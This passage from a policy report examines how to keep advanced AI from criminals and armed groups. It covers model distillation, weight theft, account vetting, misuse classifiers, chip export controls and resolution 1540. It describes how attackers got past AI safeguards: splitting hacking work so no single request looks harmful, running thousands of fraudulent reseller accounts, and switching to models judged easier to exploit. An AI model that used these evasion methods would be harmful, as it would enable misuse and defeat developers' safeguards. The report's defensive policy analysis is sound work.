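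Dangerous abilities may carry over more easily. Anthropic reported from its own research that a distilled model could gain abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the copy acquiring general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task. This is plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so independent tests would be valuable.

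The company that makes the copy can add its own safeguards, but users can remove them if it publishes the weights, as several of the accused companies do. Distillation by a large company can therefore help a small armed group that could never afford to distil a model itself. The American agencies allege that Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the open-weight model that completed UK AISI's simulated attack. If they are right, some of Kimi K3's ability to carry out the attack may have come from a closed model. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much, since the company also did its own training.

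A criminal group might also distil a narrow skill into a small open-weight model. It might not need accounts with the original developer, because it could buy saved conversations. Anthropic reported that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of people's conversations with Claude from data sellers. A criminal group could presumably do the same, though there is no public case of this.

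### Stealing the weights

The best-known criminal case of AI theft involved trade secrets about Google's computing hardware and software, not model weights. In 2024 US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for stealing the secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A leak at the French developer Mistral is closer to weight theft. In January 2024 its chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. The customer already had the file, so nobody had to break into Mistral's own network.

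Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published the standard study of the problem, *Securing AI Model Weights*, at the American research institute RAND in 2024. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. They also defined five security levels by the strongest kind of attacker that the developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
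|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading State cyber agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable States in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

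Most of the non-State actors that concern UNIDIR belong in the first three rows. A developer that reached level 3 would probably keep its weights from these actors, unless a State stole the weights and then passed them on or lost control of them. The US National Security Agency similarly lost control of attack tools, which hackers published in 2017 and which criminals and other governments soon used.

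The RAND researchers recommended keeping copies of the weights on only a few tightly controlled systems, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outsiders to test the defences. They thought level 5 was out of reach at the time and would require help from national security agencies.

Developers can make a model harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the data centre, because model files are large. A 1,500-gigabyte model can be copied out in about 20 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about two weeks, which gives security staff much longer to notice it. The model can still serve users under this limit because its answers are short pieces of text that need far less capacity. The limit does little to stop someone who can carry a drive out of the building.

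The budgets in the table date from before AI could do much of a hacker's work. If a few operators with Claude could do the work of ten people in 2025, as Klein estimated, a criminal group with a row 3 budget may now be able to attempt an operation closer to those in row 4. A developer that assessed its security against the attackers of 2024 could therefore be overestimating how secure it is.

Developers' own claims are difficult to compare with this scale. When Anthropic introduced stricter protection in May 2025, it said the measures were meant for non-State attackers and did not cover sophisticated insiders or States that specifically targeted the company. That is probably near level 3, with a gap in protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels to recommend how well the industry should protect models with certain dangerous abilities, but this doesn't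 show how secure the company's own weights are. Developers have good reason to withhold the details, since a list of weaknesses would help thieves, but an independent auditor could check their security in private.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes some of this. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They promise to keep a register of everywhere they store the weights, encrypt them, restrict access and have the defences tested. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and following the code is one way to show compliance. Several large developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

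The code exempts a model from these duties if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is sensible, because guarding a model is pointless when criminals can get a better one for free. Open-weight models are three to nine months behind closed ones, so preventing the theft of a closed model delays criminals' access to its capabilities by perhaps that long.

### Controlling access, step by step

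A company can begin to control access by checking account holders' identities. Anthropic can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from a country that the company doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It has also tightened checks on applications from students, security researchers and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited these routes most often.

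Attackers can use stolen credentials to get around such checks. A customer's programs connect to the model with an access key, which works like a long password. ShinyHunters affiliates used a key stolen from one company, a verified customer, to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

Classifiers then examine the user's requests and the model's answers, and they work best when a single exchange is plainly dangerous. GTG-1002 split up its work so that no single exchange was, and distillation requests can look even more innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt for the model to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

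Developers therefore also look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, which can reveal that accounts belong together. A limit on each account would probably not be enough. In the June figures for Alibaba, nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts come to about 1,160 per account, or roughly 13 a day if spread evenly over three months. Many honest customers use a chatbot more than that.

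A developer can close an account once it is confident the account is abusive, but a determined user will open another. Chinese companies mostly reached Claude through resellers, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organisation before it acts, so that it can close them together, but the abuse continues during the investigation.

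Bans also push users towards other developers. According to Anthropic, researchers at Z.ai gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American company's model because they judged both easier to exploit. This is good evidence that Fable's safeguards worked. It also suggests that a developer's weakest available model can matter as much as its best-protected one.

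Sharing information about misuse makes it harder for malicious actors to move from one AI company to another. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. In one case, the makers of a network of deceptive dating apps used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for pictures and short replies. No single company could see the whole operation, so Anthropic told the others what it had found.

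Staged access is the strictest of these controls, because most people never get access to the restricted model. Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at hacking, to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing. It made Fable to give the public some of the same abilities with more safeguards. OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It said a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

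In September Anthropic reported that it had found no one using Mythos models for malicious hacking or trying to distil them. That is encouraging, but a model with few, carefully chosen users would probably attract less abuse even without monitoring. Staged access also makes those few users' accounts especially worth stealing.

### False refusals

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can block mostly legitimate ones. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them malicious. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest will block 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so more than 99 per cent of the requests it blocks will be legitimate.

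The developer can either loosen the classifier, which lets more attacks through, or ask for more information about the user. Security testers have a particular problem because their honest explanation is the same one GTG-1002 made up. Proof of employment would distinguish them from most impostors, but an independent researcher or a student may have none.

Biology poses a similar problem. One researcher used Claude to build a collection of animal venom components and a program for designing new ones. The stated goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, but parts of the work could also help someone develop a paralysing agent. Anthropic's classifier allowed the work because it is designed to keep novices away from known biological weapons. The company concluded that a classifier can't reliably determine an expert's intent, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced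 biological capabilities. This would reduce both false refusals and misuse among vetted users, but everyone else would lose access to those capabilities.

### Privacy

Monitoring works only if the developer can see and keep some of what its customers write. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores none of it. They may have good reasons, such as medical confidentiality or trade secrets, but Anthropic found that researchers linked to hostile States had abused such agreements. The company wants enough data kept to detect misuse in biology.

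The distillation campaigns showed how much a developer can learn from users' requests. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. An engineer who thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi therefore sent internal code and working passwords from major Chinese firms to Anthropic, an American company. Requests forwarded by DeepSeek exposed login details for a Russian government database.

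If Anthropic's account is correct, Moonshot and DeepSeek betrayed their customers' trust. But the episode also shows why a foreign government might distrust an American developer's monitoring, even when its purpose is safety, since the records used to detect an attack can also contain a ministry's secrets. Anthropic argues that what developers learn this way can give governments early warning of dangerous research. That is true, but it is also a form of intelligence gathering. Shorter storage periods and strict rules on which employees may read conversations would reduce the risk without ending monitoring.

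### Who chooses the users

At present, the developer mostly decides who can use its models, within export laws. Anthropic excludes users in countries including China, Russia and Iran, as well as foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It banned the venom researcher for evading these restrictions, not for proven harmful intent. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to State institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

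A user's location is a crude guide to intent, but a company can check it more easily. A company can also close an account within minutes, whereas a court or an international body might take months. But a company that chooses its own users has commercial interests and little obligation to explain its decisions, and a laboratory it rejects may have nowhere to appeal.

A government could set the criteria instead, and require reasons for a refusal and a way to challenge it. This would be fairer within one country, but it would do less for a hospital in a country the government regards as an adversary. China would also be unlikely to accept an American list of trustworthy users as neutral. An international vetting body might have more legitimacy, but its members would have to agree on whom to trust with tools useful for both defence and espionage. They would also have to persuade private companies,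 or the governments that regulate them, to follow its decisions.

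## Export controls on AI chips and model weights

Export controls let a government restrict the chips and model weights that leave its territory, before any AI company opens an account for a user. So far, governments have aimed these controls mainly at other States, above all China. The controls have much less effect on armed groups and criminals, who need far fewer chips than a State does.

### How an export control works

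An export control starts with a list of items that need a licence. Officials usually describe the items by technical features, such as a chip's processing speed, because a list of brand names would soon be out of date. An exporter whose product matches a description applies for a licence and tells the government who the buyer is, where the goods are going and what they are for.

Officials then check the end user, the person or company that will use the product. For example, a trading firm in Singapore may be buying chips for a data centre in another country. Officials can ask for a signed statement, find out who owns the firm, or visit the site after delivery. Customs officers, investigators and prosecutors enforce the system against people who ship without a licence or lie to get one.

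Each stage has weaknesses. A manufacturer can design a product that falls just below the limit on the list. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did this for China after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022. An honest buyer can later resell the product to a dishonest one. Enforcement also depends on how many inspectors a country has. Resolution 1540 obliges every State to control exports related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but no UN rule does the same for AI.

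### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments coordinate their export control lists so that a buyer who can't get a licence in one country doesn't go to the next. The main forum for conventional arms and dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 participating States. Membership is voluntary, the members decide by consensus, and the lists they agree on are not binding. Each member puts the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions.

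In the European Union, for example, the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) combines the Wassenaar list with those of similar arrangements, and it is binding under EU law in every member country.

The Wassenaar Arrangement makes decisions by consensus and includes Russia, whose behaviour since its full-scale attack on Ukraine had made agreement difficult, according to the European Commission (2025). Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that in November 2025 the EU therefore added, for the first time, items related to emerging technologies that the members of multilateral export control arrangements had not jointly agreed on. This gets around the consensus rule, but a buyer may still find a seller in a country that hasn't adopted the same controls. China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

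### Why published weights fall outside the lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) excludes technology "in the public domain" and basic scientific research from its controls, and has a similar exclusion for software. National lists, including the one Global Affairs Canada publishes, repeat these exclusions. The arrangement defines technology or software as in the public domain if it is available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright does not count as such a restriction.

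If the members added the weights of very capable models to the list, a developer would need a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad, but not to publish them for everyone. This seems absurd if the aim is to keep the weights from terrorists. The exclusion makes more sense for its original purpose, which was to let scientists publish and to spare officials from policing information that anyone can already read.

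Export rules are less clear for weights published under a licence that limits who may use the model or pass it on, because a lawyer could argue that such a model is not in the public domain. If a court agreed, a developer that tried to prevent misuse through its licence could face stricter export rules than one that imposed no conditions. Governments could fix this by writing a rule specifically for weights, but adding it to the Wassenaar list would require every member's consent.

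### The American diffusion rule of 2025

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first export control specifically for model weights on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists keeping advanced models from "malicious actors" as one aim and mentions chemical and biological weapons, but the rule mostly sorted buyers by country.

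For chips, it exempted a group of close allies, as well as small orders to any country without a US arms embargo. Other countries each had an allocation, and BIS would normally approve licences until that was used up and refuse them afterwards. A large American or allied cloud company could get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world if it kept at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. A company with 100,000 such chips could have put up to 7,000 in Brazil.

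The control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). It also covered some models that companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less capable than the best open-weight model.

These exemptions would have made the control temporary for any given model, since open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. They also meant that the rule did not cover the weights non-State actors could most easily get. The rule's requirement for secure storage of the most advanced models held abroad might have affected these actors most, since it would have made theft harder.

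The rule never took practical effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May. BIS did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the withdrawal removed the country groups and the control on model weights but kept more targeted controls on chips.

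### Chip sales to China in 2026

The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip controls since then. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the conditions that BIS set the following month. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers. The United States also charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.

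The Chinese government then held up many of the deliveries because it wanted its companies to use Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, although several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

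A day earlier, BIS had restricted the renting of advanced chips in other countries' data centres, which lets Chinese companies use the chips without importing them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide a company headquartered in a restricted country with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

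The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre in Norway that bought its chips years ago may need permission before it rents a large share of them to a Chinese company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by having an intermediary train a model for it, because this also counts as access. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports them.

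BIS may not have the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it thought it needed new legislation. Congress had not passed the bill when the new rule came out, so a data-centre company might challenge the rule in court.

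### Smuggling

In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China without licences. According to the charges, the group used a company posing as a property business and shipped the goods through Malaysia and Thailand. Between October 2024 and January 2025 it allegedly delivered 400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model. Investigators stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100 chips and the other of 50 separate H200 chips.

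In November 2026, BIS introduced a licence requirement for Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries. The others are Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). American officials think chips sent to these five countries are more likely than normal to end up in China.

There is no reliable public count of smuggled chips, because successful smuggling goes unreported. Nvidia said in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia benefits from weaker controls, but its comparison is fair for cases like the one in Florida. Four hundred chips make little difference to China but would be a huge supply for an armed group.

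### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are after export, which could be an inspection, a statement by the company that has them, or a signal from the chip itself. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law. A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips one generation newer than the H200 for at least 18 months.

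The signal's delay shows how far away the chip could be. Data in an optical cable travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be in Shanghai, which is more than 3,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because the network may just be busy.

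In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account.

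On 30 November Nvidia moved to require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its monitoring software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software combines server data with measurements of signal delay and covers more than 100,000 chips. This is good evidence that tracking is feasible in data centres that cooperate, but weaker evidence that it would work against a smuggler who keeps stolen chips off the internet.

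Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version of the bill allows periodic inspections, which give a dishonest company time to put things in order before the inspectors arrive. She argues that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do. She says she has no legal expertise, but the point doesn't depend on any. The bill also gives the government up to a year to introduce the requirement.

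Tracking would show where a chip is but would not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter system in 2027, in which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could run. That would make stolen chips much less useful. It would also let whoever issues the licences shut down a foreign hospital's computers, and many governments would refuse to buy chips on those terms.

### How many chips a malicious actor needs

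The number of chips needed depends on whether somebody wants to train a leading model or only run one. Take training first, at the 10^26 operations that the diffusion rule used as its limit. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is about 40 per cent of an H200's theoretical maximum at the precision commonly used for training:

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

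10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

The company has to keep all these chips working together for more than nine months. At $30,000 each, they would cost $300 million, and they would draw about 7 megawatts of electricity, not counting cooling. A State or a large company could do this, and each of the Chinese internet companies that obtained about 10,000 H200s has enough chips for such a run. An armed group almost certainly could not do it, and would find it very hard to hide.

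The 400 chips in the Florida case would not change this. If each A100 also ran at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, it would sustain about 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, and all 400 together would need about 63 years.

Running a model that somebody else has trained takes much less. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, about the size of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2, needs one byte of memory for each weight at a common level of precision. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory:

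1.05 trillion bytes = 1,050 gigabytes

1,050 ÷ 141 = 7.4, so eight chips

Eight H200s fit in a single server and leave 78 gigabytes free for the model's working data. If each weight were stored in half a byte, four chips would be enough. The training run needs 1,250 times as many chips as the eight-chip server, which is the main reason chip controls affect States and small groups so differently. To keep eight chips from a determined buyer, officials would have to control the sale of individual servers, including second-hand ones.

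The calculation is also based on a very large model. Smaller models run on gaming computers, and software that recognises vehicles can run on a cheap board small enough for a drone. Customs officers have no practical way to keep such hardware from armed groups without restricting ordinary electronics.

Chip controls can still affect these groups through the models they download. Chinese companies train many of the best open-weight models, so if they had fewer chips, free models might improve more slowly. An American developer with plenty of chips could cancel this out by publishing a stronger model, and it would not need a US export licence to do so.

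### Renting instead of buying

A small group can rent the eight chips instead of buying them. If a cloud company charges $4 an hour for each H200, a week's use of eight costs about $5,400. The group can rent in whichever country customer checks are weakest.

The rule on remote access hardly affects groups using eight chips, about 1 per cent of the 750 that trigger the licence requirement. The threshold is already strict by the standards of large-scale training, since 750 H200s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. WilmerHale calls it notably low and notes that the diffusion rule let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order, without a licence. BIS could cover groups with eight chips by cutting the threshold a hundredfold, but it would then have to license thousands of ordinary customers.

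The rule also uses the wrong test for stopping criminals or terrorists, because it applies to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in a restricted country. Katten's list of these countries includes Myanmar, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups use drones. But such a group could set up a front company in Dubai or London that would easily pass as an ordinary customer.

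The rule may help most by encouraging record-keeping. Exporters must find out whether a data centre checks who owns its customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. A data centre that already collects these details for large customers could do the same for small ones. Police could then trace a server used in an attack to a name and a payment, even if the name was false. A general duty to check identities would work better against non-State actors than any limit on computing power, though it would add costs for students and small firms and need many countries to adopt it.

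### Lost sales and rival industries

Chip companies object that the controls cost them sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that demand from other customers was high enough that total revenue would not fall. That holds while Nvidia can sell everything it makes, but if demand fell, the loss of Chinese customers would hurt its revenue much more.

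Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia for years, was more worried about the long term. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes his view that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". If Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they have a strong reason to buy Chinese ones, which gives Chinese manufacturers money to improve their chips. The United States would then lose the sales and the ability to restrict the supply.

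There is some evidence for this. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips were taking over China's domestic market by August 2026. But the United States was allowing H200 sales at the time, and the Chinese government was holding them back. Years of restrictions had probably strengthened China's effort to replace American chips, but loosening the controls did not end it.

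Supporters of the controls want to slow that effort by restricting chipmaking equipment. The Match Act, the third measure that Congress plans to attach to the defence bill, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to limit sales of this equipment to China. This could preserve the American advantage for some years, but it would also extend the dispute to more countries and companies. It would not stop a militia from running AI on a single server.

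### Resentment in excluded countries

ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the meaning of national security and abusing export controls. In *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Such a dispute can make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals, even though neither wants those groups to have it.

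American officials can answer that the controls of late 2026 are narrower than the diffusion rule, which would have restricted most of the world. BIS reviews applications for the five newly restricted countries individually, and most countries can still buy advanced chips for customers outside the restricted list. This is a reasonable reply to European governments but less convincing in Malaysia, where American companies can import the chips without a licence if their suppliers file monthly reports, while Malaysian companies need permission. Such differences reinforce the complaint, familiar from UN debates, that a few countries want to keep AI to themselves.

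The United States also needs the cooperation of the countries it restricts, because customs officers in a place like Kuala Lumpur can inspect a suspicious crate when officials in Washington may see only the paperwork. BIS says it will consider how well each government cooperates when deciding on licences, and it has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Those records could help investigators find a large hidden cluster, though a single server would be easy to miss.

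## Security Council resolution 1540 as a precedent for AI

The Wassenaar lists are voluntary, but resolution 1540 requires every UN member to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-State actors, even if it never signed a treaty against those weapons. This makes the resolution the closest precedent for a worldwide duty to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors, and it already applies to a few uses of AI.

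The Security Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council give binding orders when it finds a threat to peace. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) observed that adopting the resolution was quicker than negotiating a treaty, but that its effect would largely depend on whether the monitoring committee and supportive governments could get it carried out worldwide.

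### What States must do

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) begins by banning States from giving "any form of support" to non-State actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. An intelligence service that paid for a militia's nerve-agent laboratory would therefore break the ban even if it supplied no chemicals.

States must also pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-State actors from making, possessing, transporting or using the weapons. These laws must cover failed attempts, as well as accomplices, helpers and financiers. Without such a law, police who found a cult growing anthrax might be able to charge it only with breaching health regulations.

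The most laborious duty is for states to control the weapons and their ingredients within their borders. For example, a laboratory that holds a dangerous bacterium must keep count of its samples and lock them up. Police and customs officers must look for smuggled samples, and export officials must check who will use the ones that leave legally. The controls also cover goods passing through a country and the firms that finance or transport them.

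Each government decides how to implement resolution 1540, because the Council required "appropriate effective" measures without defining either word. The Council was less strict about control lists, which it only called on States to develop "when necessary".

### Whom and what the definitions cover

In the resolution, "non-State actor" means anyone who acts without a State's lawful authority, so the term can include companies, universities and private researchers as well as terrorists. This broad definition causes few problems for nerve gas, which hardly any private organisation has a good reason to own, but it would matter much more for AI, because private companies develop most of it.

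Resolution 1540 defines "means of delivery" as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed for such use". Most drones therefore fall outside the definition.

"Related materials" are materials, equipment and technology that could help someone design, develop, produce or use the weapons, and that are covered by a relevant treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list. An industrial fermenter may qualify. A kitchen pot can also hold a bacterial culture, but it does not qualify because no control list includes it.

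Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, concluded that dual-use technology seems to fall outside the resolution, because the resolution's provisions refer to things made specifically for spreading these weapons. That is true of the definition of means of delivery, but related materials only have to be capable of contributing to a weapon. Related materials could therefore include dual-use AI, provided that a treaty, an arrangement or a list covers it.

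### The committee and its record

A committee of all 15 Council members monitors how States carry out the resolution, with the help of a group of experts. The committee collects national reports, trains officials and puts governments that need help in touch with those that offer it. It can't punish a State that does nothing, because the Council only gave it the task of reporting back. The Council could take further measures, but any permanent member could veto them.

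Most governments have sent a first report but have been much slower to update it. By August 2025, 185 of the 193 member States had submitted one, and the United Nations had received 539 reports, or about three per reporting State in two decades. Only two States had sent additional information in the latest reporting period. Liberia, for example, has not submitted a report since 2013.

A report lists the measures that a government has taken or plans to take, so the number of reports doesn't show how many borders are well guarded. The committee's latest comprehensive review, in 2022, found significant progress, but its Chair told the Council in November 2025 that full implementation remained "a long-term task", according to the United Nations. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, reports that only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the South-East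 Asian regional organisation, had national export control laws. The work can be considerable for a small government. Costa Rica brought together more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions to prepare its national plan.

Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) says the committee had only six of its nine experts in March 2026. Every committee member must approve what the experts propose to do. Russia wants to keep them under strict direction, while the United States wants to give them more freedom. The UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* says "unwarranted objections" have kept the experts from attending regional and thematic events.

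In 2025 the committee failed to agree on a programme of work, even after six revisions. The 2026 programme passed almost unchanged, partly because the British diplomats who drafted it deliberately left out subjects likely to cause disagreement, as one of them told UNODA. AI controls would probably cause disagreement too.

### A language model and a biological weapon

Resolution 1540 requires national law to prohibit members of an extremist group from developing a biological weapon or trying to, whether they got their instructions from a language model, a textbook or a biologist. The law also has to cover people who assist them. It is less clear whether it has to cover early planning, because many legal systems don't treat that as an attempt, and the Council did not specify where development begins.

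The resolution probably doesn't cover the model itself. The model is technology that could contribute to a weapon, but language models generally aren't on control lists, and published weights usually fall under the public-domain exclusion. A developer who releases a general-purpose model without knowing about the group therefore wouldn't normally break a law based on the resolution.

Enforcement depends on somebody noticing the plan. If the group uses an open-weight model, the police may learn nothing until somebody orders suspicious supplies.

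### A biological design tool sold abroad

A biological design tool is a program trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, that proposes new molecules with the properties a user wants. If the exporting country's control list includes such a tool, and the tool could contribute to a weapon, Resolution 1540 requires the government to control the sale and check the buyer. The resolution requires no export control on a tool that no list, treaty or arrangement covers, however dangerous the tool is.

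Existing control lists cover only a small part of this field. The Australia Group is an informal arrangement of countries that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological items. Following the group, the United States began in 2021 to control software for DNA-making machines if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. A stand-alone program that suggests new proteins would probably not meet that description.

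Even a tool on an export control list is hard to stop at a border, because the buyer can download it or use it through an account. A country without an export control law can do little about either kind of sale.

### An armed drone with automated targeting

Resolution 1540 does not cover a drone that selects its own targets and carries ordinary explosives. Explosives are not nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and automated targeting does not change that. If a group loaded the same drone with nerve agent, the resolution would require national laws against chemical weapons to apply to the group. The drone itself would count as a means of delivery only if somebody had specially designed it for this use. A prosecutor might argue that fitting a spray tank counts as special design, but the company that sold the original camera drone would face little legal risk.

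Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is more relevant here. It is also binding, and it requires States to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists. But governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and a camera drone is not yet a weapon when a shop sells it.

Resolution 1540 therefore barely applies to UNIDIR's case study on drones. It applies to the case study on language models only where someone uses a model to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so it does not cover an AI-assisted ransomware attack on a hospital.

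### How much AI helps with these weapons

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) examines how AI could change the path to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) published the paper, and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the research. Over a year, the project team reviewed the literature, interviewed and surveyed specialists, and held a workshop with people from government, universities and industry. They concluded that the change so far is evolutionary and that AI has not removed the main barriers.

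Their argument rests on the number of stages in a weapons programme, which they list as research, acquisition of materials, production, weaponisation and delivery. AI helps most with research, where much of the work is already digital, but a group has to complete every stage.

Modest help from AI at every stage can raise a group's chance of success more than perfect help at the first stage alone. Suppose a group has a 50 per cent chance of completing each of the five stages, and success at one doesn't affect the others. Its chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. If AI made the research certain to succeed, the overall chance would double to about 6 per cent, even though the other four stages would be as hard as before. If AI instead raised the chance at every stage to 60 per cent, the overall chance would be about 8 per cent.

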